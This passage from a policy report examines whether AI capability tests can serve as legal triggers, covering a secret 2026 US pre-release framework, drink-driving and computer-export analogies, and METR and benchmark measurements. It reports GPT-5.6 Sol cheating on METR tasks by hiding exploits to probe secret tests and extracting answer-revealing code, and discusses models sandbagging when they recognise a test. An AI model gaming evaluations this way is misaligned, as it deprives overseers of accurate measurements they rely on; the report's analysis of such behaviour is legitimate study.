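The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and smaller laboratories worried that "government-approved" models would gain an advantage (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

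Fortune also cites reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. If so, coverage does not depend on capability alone. An open-weight model that was equally good at hacking would not be covered, although checking it before release would be more valuable because its developer could not withdraw it afterward.

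Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release products, and who could use them, without congressional oversight. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

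Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's account of the government's letter of 30 October, describes the withheld records. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 launch, so officials were apparently approving partners five weeks before they had a finished framework. The site had found no court ruling on the refusal to release the records by early November.

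One ground for withholding the framework is the exemption for classified national security information. But in August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. A White House spokesperson seemed to confirm this in a remark quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials may have classified the framework later, or the August accounts may have been wrong.

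In September, more than two dozen groups from left and right asked for the framework to be published, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists both Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the free-market R Street Institute as signatories. The framework was still secret in December. But Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise to investigate AI policy. A subpoena may therefore obtain the framework, which the lawsuit has so far failed to do.

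The administration also added a second voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. It needs no trigger because it applies to the companies that signed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists their promises, which include internal controls and an independent external audit. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

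### The case for a secret test

Keeping the test classified is one answer to Heim and Koessler's objection that capability tests are easy to game. To get a lower score without knowing the questions, Bramling would have to make its model worse at hacking in general, which is roughly what the government would want.

Publishing the cyber test would also help attackers by showing a hostile government which kinds of exploit American agencies know how to look for, and so which ones they might miss. Hickok (2026) accepts this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she opposes most of the arrangement.

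Keeping the test secret gives less protection against developers who take part, because the order allows agencies to share assessments with them and sets no limit on repeat submissions. Suppose the test has 100 tasks, a model qualifies if it solves at least 50, and Bramling's model has a 52% chance of solving each one. The model would score below 50 by chance about 31% of the time. If Bramling submitted five slightly different versions without seeing any of the questions, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one escaping designation would be 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%.

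Under a voluntary scheme, however, a company can avoid designation by not submitting its model. Gaming matters much more when testing is compulsory, but secrecy is also hardest to justify then, because companies would owe duties under a test they could not see. The worry about attackers applies to both kinds of testing, but it justifies only part of the secrecy. An examining board can publish its syllabus and pass mark while keeping the questions secret, and De Mooy thinks the government could likewise name the kinds of capability that lead to designation, as it has long published the thresholds for computer exports.

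### Notice, appeal and the licensing charge

Step 4 gives a developer some notice, since Bramling can ask about its own model and get an answer. But the NSA can only test a model that exists, so the answer comes too late to affect the decision to train it. The order also gives Bramling no right to know the reasons for the answer and no way to appeal, so it falls well short of the fair notice a binding law would need.

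Even when a legal standard is vague, companies can learn from the reasons courts publish in other companies' cases. With a secret test and an unexplained decision, Bramling would learn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases only that the government may intervene.

Organisations that want early access have the same difficulty. De Mooy says that roughly 100 have access and that there are no published criteria for joining them. Just Security quotes lawyers at A&O Shearman who advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical White House that gives one political party an advanced model before an election and refuses it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it if it did.

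Several critics say the system amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI must have had them in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the timing, and the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that federal procurement could also subject developers that sell to the government to the licensing that the order disclaims.

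Others defend the order because it stops short of licensing. Kristian Stout, quoted in International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, prefers it to proposals under which every model would need "a federal permission slip", though he warns that it could become a gatekeeping regime that favours established companies. The criticism that the order amounts to licensing applies better to the government's conduct in June than to the order itself. The Commerce Department could have restricted Anthropic's models even if Trump had never signed the order, and publishing the framework would not remove that power.

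### Are capability triggers now feasible?

In 2023 and 2024 the main objection to capability triggers was that nobody could measure dangerous capabilities reliably enough. By 2026 the US government had a test it was willing to base decisions on. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark able to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier foundation for review than Biden's order had. The argument is strong if the benchmark can do that.

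Nobody outside the scheme has seen how often the classified test gives the same model the same result, or whether a second team would agree with the NSA. Nobody has confirmed that the threshold is a score. It could be a judgement that officials reach after looking at many results. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December the NSA called recent discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to encryption. It also reports a joint statement in which the NSA and two other offices said that AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statements are compatible, but outsiders have no published measure for working out how serious the government thinks the danger is.

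The scheme also avoids the conditions that make a legal trigger difficult. Only a few companies take part, and officials know them by name and do not need an easy way to decide which of several hundred models to test. A company that disagrees with a designation can decline to give access, so officials have not had to defend the test in court. Cyber capability is also the easiest to test, because testers can check results much more quickly than in biology.

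The test covers only developers that choose to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline or the criteria are too narrow. Bramling could keep Wren to itself until release, and the NSA would learn how capable it was only when everyone else did. Making the test compulsory would require an act of Congress or an existing statutory power, and the order invokes no statute. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block an attempt to compel testing without either.

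The European Commission has discretion when it designates a model, but it must apply public criteria, and the developer can later ask for a reassessment. The 2026 US order provides neither protection, and their absence, rather than official discretion, disqualifies its test as a legal trigger. The order can do without them only because designation imposes no formal obligations. So far, it shows that officials can use capability tests to negotiate with a handful of cooperative companies, but it is weak evidence that such a test could bind a company that wanted to stay out.

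## Properties a capability metric needs to serve as a legal trigger

A capability test like the NSA's could bind an unwilling company only if the company could predict the results and a court could check them. Two earlier government attempts to turn something hard to define into a number with legal consequences help show what a measure of AI capability would need. Governments have used drivers' blood alcohol levels this way for more than eighty years, but the theoretical speed of a computer stopped tracking the danger lawmakers had in mind within about a decade.

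### Alcohol in the blood

New York passed the first American law against drunk driving in 1910. To prove the offence of "driving while intoxicated", a police officer recorded how the driver behaved and then testified about it in court in quite vague terms (Voas and Fell, 2011, *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems*).

In 1938 the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, drafted a model law on breath-test evidence. According to Indiana Legal Archive's *Drunkenness*, it set three bands of blood alcohol, measured in grams per 100 millilitres. At 0.05% or less, a court was to treat the driver as not under the influence. At 0.15% or more, it presumed that the driver was. In between, the reading counted only alongside other evidence. Indiana adopted the scheme in 1939, and *CDC Grand Rounds*, from the US public health agency, reports that many states had set a 0.15% limit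 by the 1950s. The upper band worked much like the AI Act's presumption at 10^25 operations.

Scandinavia set blood alcohol limits for drivers before anyone had good evidence on crashes. In 1964, researchers in Grand Rapids, Michigan, published a comparison of drivers who had crashed with drivers who had not. Allsop, who worked on the data at the time, reports in *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* (2020) that the risk of a crash nearly doubled by a blood alcohol level of 0.08% to 0.10% and rose rapidly after that. Within a few years, much of Europe and North America had also set limits, most of them at 0.08% or 0.10%.

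Instruments also improved over the same period. The Breathalyzer let ordinary police officers produce evidence at a local station, and by the 1970s they had accurate handheld testers for the roadside. Legislatures could then pass *per se* laws, which make the reading itself the offence. In *Consideration of a Per Se Law for Driving Under the Influence*, a study for Virginia, Mapp expected such a law to remove the need for supporting police testimony. According to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, Nebraska passed the first state *per se* law, with a limit of 0.15%, and driving at 0.08% is now illegal in all fifty states.

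Governments have changed the limit several times, nearly always downwards, because the evidence improved. The Grand Rapids figures mostly reflected minor collisions. Later data on fatal crashes, which Allsop also reports, put the risk at about double by 0.03%, five times by 0.05% and ten times by 0.08%. Most EU countries had moved to 0.05% by 2012. The risk rises throughout this range, so the evidence does not establish one correct limit. *Impact of a New Law to Reduce the Legal Blood Alcohol Concentration Limit* gives limits of 0.02% in Sweden and 0.03% in Japan. But nobody has had to replace blood alcohol concentration as the measure, because alcohol affects drivers today much as it did in 1939.

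Drivers escape the test mainly by refusing it. American drivers who refuse usually lose their licence for a time, which can be better for them than a conviction. Voas and Fell found refusal rates as high as 71% in some states.

### The speed of computers

US export controls on supercomputers were meant to keep powerful machines away from weapons programmes in countries such as China and Russia. Officials set the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and had to raise it repeatedly. Manufacturers could calculate a machine's rating before a sale. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, pointed out that the rating measured raw speed and did not show how well a machine would run any particular program.

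The limit reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. Earlier limits had become outdated quickly. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a civilian buyer in China needed a licence in 1996 for anything above 7,000 MTOPS, but by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000.

Officials justified the increases mostly by pointing to what was on the market. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the 2002 increase followed the launch of a new Intel chip, and that a popular server with 32 of these chips came to exactly 190,000 MTOPS. The law required the President to assess the military uses of computers at each new level, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that his reports covered only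 some of these uses and did not explain how any of them would affect national security. Since no evidence connected a particular speed with a particular danger, officials had little basis for refusing the next increase.

The rating also stopped ranking computers correctly. Clusters of ordinary machines had reached 70,000 MTOPS by 2000, when the limit for China was 28,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes two further faults. The formula counted short, low-precision operations, which cheap chips had started performing in large numbers for sound and video. This could overstate a machine's scientific ability by a factor of two. The formula also gave too little weight to *vector* computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful for weapons research.

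The 2006 replacement counts only high-precision operations and multiplies the total by 0.9 for a vector machine or 0.3 for any other. If a vector machine and an ordinary one each have a peak speed of 2 trillion such operations per second, the vector machine scores 1.8 and the ordinary one 0.6, so with the limit at 0.75 only the vector machine needs a licence. The Bureau called the 0.3 a "rough approximation". The limit has since risen, including after a 2015 meeting of the countries that coordinate these controls, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

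Congress had written the old measure into a 1998 statute, which made it hard to remove. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would support ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the statute required him to keep them. The House rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

Blood alcohol limits have lasted because they are tied to a fixed danger. MTOPS thresholds compared computers with one another, so they went out of date as computers improved. Training compute thresholds have the same weakness. A capability threshold would be more like a blood alcohol limit if it described a harm, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and more like an MTOPS threshold if it were set at the performance of last year's best model.

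### Whether the score reflects the model

A measure has *validity* if, across every kind of model the law might cover, models with higher scores are more able to cause the harm the law addresses. A law that uses an invalid measure puts its duties on the wrong companies. A written virology exam may not be valid. A model might answer every question and still be no use to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying for lack of practical skill. A specialised protein-design model might fail the exam and be more dangerous.

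*Reliability* means that repeated tests of the same model, by the same team or another competent one, put it on the same side of the cut-off. Otherwise, Bramling could be covered in March and exempt in April without changing anything, and a court would have no reason to prefer either result. Some of the variation between tests is due to chance. In the earlier 100-task example, a model slightly better than the cut-off still had a 31% chance of scoring below it, and reducing that to 5% would take about 1,700 tasks. Adding tasks does not resolve disagreements that arise because two teams wrote different prompts.

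A capability trigger needs a *fixed elicitation standard*, which specifies how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, including the tools, fine-tuning, time and number of attempts. Suppose a developer's model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each hacking task. If testers allow one attempt per task, it scores about 20%. If they allow ten and can recognise a success, it scores about 89%. With a cut-off of 50%, the number of attempts decides whether the law applies, and a developer free to set that number would naturally choose one.

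Older measures also depended on the conditions of the test. In 1998 GAO suggested rating each computer at the highest speed to which a buyer could upgrade it, but the responsible departments did not examine the idea. Barone argues in *Breath Alcohol Tests in Michigan Can be 230 Percent Too High* that a breath reading can greatly exceed the alcohol level in venous blood while the body is still absorbing alcohol, so the result depends partly on when police take it. He is a defence lawyer making his clients' case, but any standard has to specify the conditions of the test.

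*Resistance to gaming* means that nobody can lower the score without also making the model less dangerous. Otherwise dishonest developers can avoid duties that honest ones carry. The Institute for Law & AI gives an example from arms control. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, so the Soviet Union built missiles that came down before completing a full circuit of the Earth. Bramling would be doing something similar if it trained its model to fail the kinds of question on the test and a day of fine-tuning would restore the ability.

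The model itself could also underperform, by recognising a test and doing worse than it can, even if its developer wants an honest result. This is possible because capability tests record what a model does when someone asks it to do something. In this respect they are more like a police officer's conversation with a driver than a breath test. Drunk drivers can't lower the alcohol in a breath sample by trying, but they can speak carefully and sit up straight. Voas and Fell report that American police at checkpoints, who may only question and observe drivers at first, miss about half of those over the limit.

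### Whether people can use the result in time

*Availability* means that the result exists when the duty begins. Capability tests come too late for duties during training, and a slow test may come too late even for duties that begin at release. If the only valid test takes four months, the developer has to delay the release that long or release the model without knowing whether the duty applies.

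*Checkability* means that someone other than the developer can confirm the result without relying on the developer's word. Otherwise the rule can be enforced only against developers who admit they have crossed the threshold. This requirement can rule out better measures. Before 2006 US officials considered rating computers by the speed of their memory and internal connections as well, but every alternative was either hard to define or needed even more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

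*Affordable cost* matters most for companies that turn out to have no duties. If a test cost $500,000, requiring it for every model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^23 operations by May 2025, at least 324 in all, would have cost at least $162 million. Testing only the 30 or so models that Epoch AI's median forecast puts above 10^26 by 2027 would cost about $15 million. Sweden used to require a doctor to examine a suspected drunk driver before prosecutors could bring a charge, but its *per se* law let them proceed on a blood test alone.

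A rule is *publishable* if officials can announce the measure, the cut-off and the method without making the test useless. Otherwise companies don't get fair notice, as with the secret benchmark under the 2026 order. The computer rules did well on this property because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* page offered companies a guide to calculating the 2006 rating themselves.

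### Whether the cut-off can last

A measure has *a scale that does not run out* if it still separates stronger models from weaker ones at the capability levels relevant to the law. This matters less for a single fixed cut-off. If the law covers any model that solves 60% of the tasks, it makes no difference that every leading model later solves all of them. But the scale must extend beyond the first cut-off if the law has a second tier for more dangerous models or if officials expect to raise the cut-off.

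A *cut-off tied to harm* is a number chosen because evidence shows how much danger there is at that level. Without such evidence, a company can fairly ask why the line is not twice as high, and regulators have no principled answer. After the Grand Rapids study, a legislator who chose a blood alcohol limit of 0.08% could say roughly how much extra risk the law allowed. No one has been able to make a similar estimate for thresholds of 190,000 MTOPS or 10^26 operations.

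The last property is *an owner able to update it*, meaning a named body with the expertise, procedure and legal power to change the cut-off, the test and, if necessary, the measure itself. Small omissions matter too. One of the computer rules contained a figure of 500 MTOPS that officials "repeatedly overlooked" when they raised the others. Drink-driving laws worked with less active owners. According to court rulings collected by the National Safety Council, the limits first came from a committee of the American Medical Association. Legislatures could take decades to revise them because the underlying science changed slowly.

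### What each kind of trigger needs

A scope trigger does not need all of these properties, because later tests can clear a harmless model like Heron. It can use a rough measure as long as it rarely misses dangerous models. A duty trigger has no later step to correct its errors, so it needs a more accurate measure and a justifiable cut-off.

| Property | Needed for | Training compute | Blood alcohol | MTOPS |
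|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Duty trigger; rough validity is enough for scope | Rough | Strong | Good at first, then poor |
| Reliability | Both | Good once counting rules are fixed | Good | Good |
| Fixed elicitation standard | Duty trigger, and scope if it uses a test | Does not apply | Mostly met | Ignored upgrades |
| Resistance to gaming | Both | Partial | Strong, except for refusals | Poor once clusters spread |
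| Availability | Both | Before training | At the roadside | Before sale |
| Checkability | Both | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Affordable cost | Both, but above all scope | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap |
| Publishable rule | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale that does not run out | Duty trigger with several tiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut-off tied to harm | Duty trigger | No | Yes, since the 1960s | No |
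| Owner able to update it | Both | Varies by law | Legislatures, slowly | Held back by Congress |

Compute scores highest on the properties that every scope trigger needs. Among these, it scores lower on checkability, because cloud providers' records show only the maximum compute a developer could have used, and on resistance to gaming, because a developer can distil a larger model. It scores lowest on validity and harm-based cut-offs, which matter most for duties. The scores therefore support the division of labour that Heim and Koessler recommend.

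The MTOPS column shows that counting ticks is a poor way to judge a metric, because MTOPS passed on availability, checkability, cost and publication and still failed. Those properties help the people who administer and obey a rule, but none of them keeps a measure connected to the danger. Officials therefore went on calculating MTOPS accurately for years after it had stopped indicating much about that danger.

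A capability-based scope trigger would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It could in principle have caught Wren, the small but strong model, and continued to catch such models as algorithms improved. But it would have to meet nearly every requirement in the table, because its results would determine which models must be tested.

### Capability metrics in legal definitions

A capability metric also has to be written into law, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes two ways to do this. A definition can give specific, objective criteria, or it can describe the capability in general terms and leave the evaluation to whoever applies it later. The paper suggests that specific criteria may suit a regulation better, particularly one that needs frequent updates, while general descriptions are more typical of a statute. Congress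 could therefore describe the dangerous capability in a statute and authorise an agency to specify the test.

The institute sees durability as the main advantage of a capability definition. It warns that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose, and a definition based directly on capability removes one layer. However, the institute sees the difficulty of measuring capability as a disadvantage.

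An AI test may also go out of date faster than a US agency can change a regulation. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports agency estimates that making a rule takes from six months to more than four years, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, such as an urgent threat to national security, and Congress can order a faster procedure.

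An agency can also adopt a test that a standards body maintains, but its regulation has to name one version and can't follow later versions automatically. Congress can include later versions in a statute. Its definition of "drug" refers to current and future editions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work of medicines. A statute could treat an AI testing standard the same way, which would keep the test current but let experts outside government change who the law covers without a vote or a public consultation.

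An agency's power to update the metric also has to be explicit. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" as one of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and a trade association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because courts deferred to agencies then. Since the Loper Bright decision, a court would decide for itself which reading of the statute is better. An agency that defined "dangerous cyber capability" without clear authority could face the same kind of lawsuit. Permission to update a compute figure might not allow the agency to switch to a capability test.

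The institute also discusses a definition that needs no cut-off tied to harm. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical as "new" if it is not on the government's list of chemicals already made in the country. A law could similarly treat a model as "frontier" until regulators understand what it can do. Someone would still have to decide when a model was well enough understood, probably with the help of a proxy.

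### Where the properties conflict

Publishing a rule makes it easier to game. Allsop describes a mild case, in which drivers who own breath testers may use them mainly to find out how much they can drink. This does little damage to the law, because a driver can only get under the limit by having less alcohol in the blood. Publishing a capability rule is equally safe if developers can only stay under the threshold by making a weaker model, but publishing the test questions makes the test useless if developers can train the model to fail those particular questions.

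A regulator can publish the rule and keep the test questions secret, as De Mooy suggests for the 2026 order. The rule might specify the type of attack, the share of tasks and the number of attempts allowed. Secrecy still makes scores harder to check, because a company that disputes its score cannot show a court that a question was faulty without seeing it.

More valid metrics are usually slower and more expensive to measure, and they become available later. The most direct way to measure uplift in biology is to have novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model, which takes months and requires a trained model. A written exam takes an afternoon and can be run on a half-trained model, but it is much weaker evidence of danger. The exam might be good enough for a scope trigger, but for a duty to withhold a model from release, a court would reasonably expect something closer to the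 laboratory trial.

A fixed elicitation standard can also make a test less valid over time. If a regulation specifies the tools that testers used in 2026, results from 2028 will be comparable with earlier ones but will understate what an attacker can do with 2028 tools. If testers may always use the best current methods, the score stays closer to the real danger, but Bramling's unchanged model could cross the threshold between two tests. Using current methods seems better for setting safeguards, since a model that has become more dangerous should have stronger safeguards. It is harder to defend for deciding which companies the law covers, because a company could come under the law without having done anything.

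Frequent updates to the test also make it hard to give developers adequate notice. A regulator who could change the test overnight would keep up with the technology, but Bramling could begin a ten-week training run outside the law's scope and be covered by the time it finished. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days' notice would prevent this, but it would leave a newly discovered danger unregulated for six months. A law could give long notice of changes to its scope and much shorter notice of changes to the safeguards it requires of developers it already covers, since those developers know to watch for them.

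## How existing capability measures compare with those properties

Suppose a law requires safeguards for every model that scores above a set threshold on a capability test, and a regulator fines Bramling for releasing one without them. Bramling replies that its model never crossed the threshold, and a court must decide whether the test result can support the fine. No frontier law in force sets such a threshold, but Bramling's lawyer could use published results from time horizons, general benchmarks, simulated cyberattacks and a laboratory trial with novices to challenge each kind of measure.

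### Time horizons

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

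METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

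p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% time horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks of three hours. A law would therefore have to name the success rate as well as the length, because this model has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%.

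A time horizon has some appeal for lawyers because a judge can understand "tasks that take a skilled person two days" more easily than a score of 60% on a benchmark, and a fixed length does not change when rivals release better models. But in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated often, and METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the answer.

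| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Against a legal line at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

If the legal threshold were 16 hours, the same test runs would put Sol below it under the usual rule and well above it under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

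None of the scoring rules is obviously wrong. If the law concerns AI systems automating research, a faked solution is worthless and should count as a failure. If it concerns hacking, a model that breaks into the hidden files of its own test has shown the relevant skill. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, though it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A legislature could choose a rule in advance, but the uncertainty would remain because both intervals in the table include 16 hours.

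METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and so did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it would be awkward evidence in a dispute because it relies on the past performance of other models and on figures from the company under test.

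A threshold at 16 hours would also sit at the edge of what METR can measure reliably. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite that January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. If a model solves most of those, few tasks remain that could show its upper limit. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

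The human times used for comparison are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for errors in them could cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. With a 30% cut, a model measured at 20 hours would drop to 14 and no longer be covered by the law. METR also corrected a mistake in its own analysis that month, which changed its published figures. Researchers should make such corrections, but a company fined on the basis of the old figures would want a refund.

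In November 2026 METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so Bramling's lawyer could dispute the claim that a task takes a week if nobody has been timed doing it.

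Results on the open-ended tasks depend on who marks them. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such work is closer to real research than a programming exercise with a hidden answer key. A few such tasks are enough to show that models are weaker on work that calls for judgement, but far too few to set a legal threshold.

It is also unclear how well horizons apply to other kinds of work. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require reading and operating a computer screen, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to between 7 and 18 minutes. Results inside companies are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that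 the real tasks models complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, whereas a company's engineers know their own systems and would finish the same work much faster. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a factor of ten, which leaves a good deal unexplained. A court that read "16 hours" on METR's suite as 16 hours of an employee's work would therefore be mistaken, as would a legislature that chose the figure for that plain meaning.

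METR also depends on the companies it tests. It evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR did not change its conclusions during that review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An opposing lawyer could not examine what METR relied on. METR also does not test every model, so a law that relied on its figures would have no figure for some models.

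### General benchmarks and indices

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare two models that never took the same test, and Epoch AI can add harder tests as old ones go out of use. This solves the problem of a scale that runs out.

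But a single number hides differences that might matter for a law. On a general index, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On software engineering alone, Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. A legal threshold of 165 would cover Astra but not Fable on the general index, and the reverse on software engineering. The software score would probably be more relevant to a law aimed at cyberattacks, but neither score was designed to measure danger. A specialised protein model like xTrimoPGLM might have no score at all.

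The differences are also small. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable equals roughly seven weeks of progress. Another Epoch AI page gives Astra 167 instead of 166, a difference that is trivial for someone choosing a model but would matter to a company close to a legal threshold. Epoch AI also notes that few benchmarks cover enough generations of models to measure long-run trends, and that progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Those tasks are underrepresented in any index built from benchmarks.

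A law could instead name a single test, but tests have been going out of date faster than agencies make rules. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later Astra scored about 98%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as the limit of what the test can measure. It says the same of Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber test, and its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. No leading model had scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, six months before Astra's result. US agencies expect to take at least about six months to make a rule.

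No one has connected a score on these tests with a level of harm. A fixed threshold could remain useful after models saturated a test if it marked the start of serious danger. But officials who set a threshold at 60% would have chosen it because it separated the leading models from the rest, and after six months it would no longer separate them.

The tests contain mistakes. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, choosing ones that models often failed. It found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote correct code every time could therefore lose marks on 16% of the test. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. If Bramling's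 model scored 79% against a threshold of 80%, a court could not tell whether these faults had raised or lowered its score.

ARC-AGI-3 scores can also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, passing it each question and carrying information from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on the same private set of games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for saving the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations.

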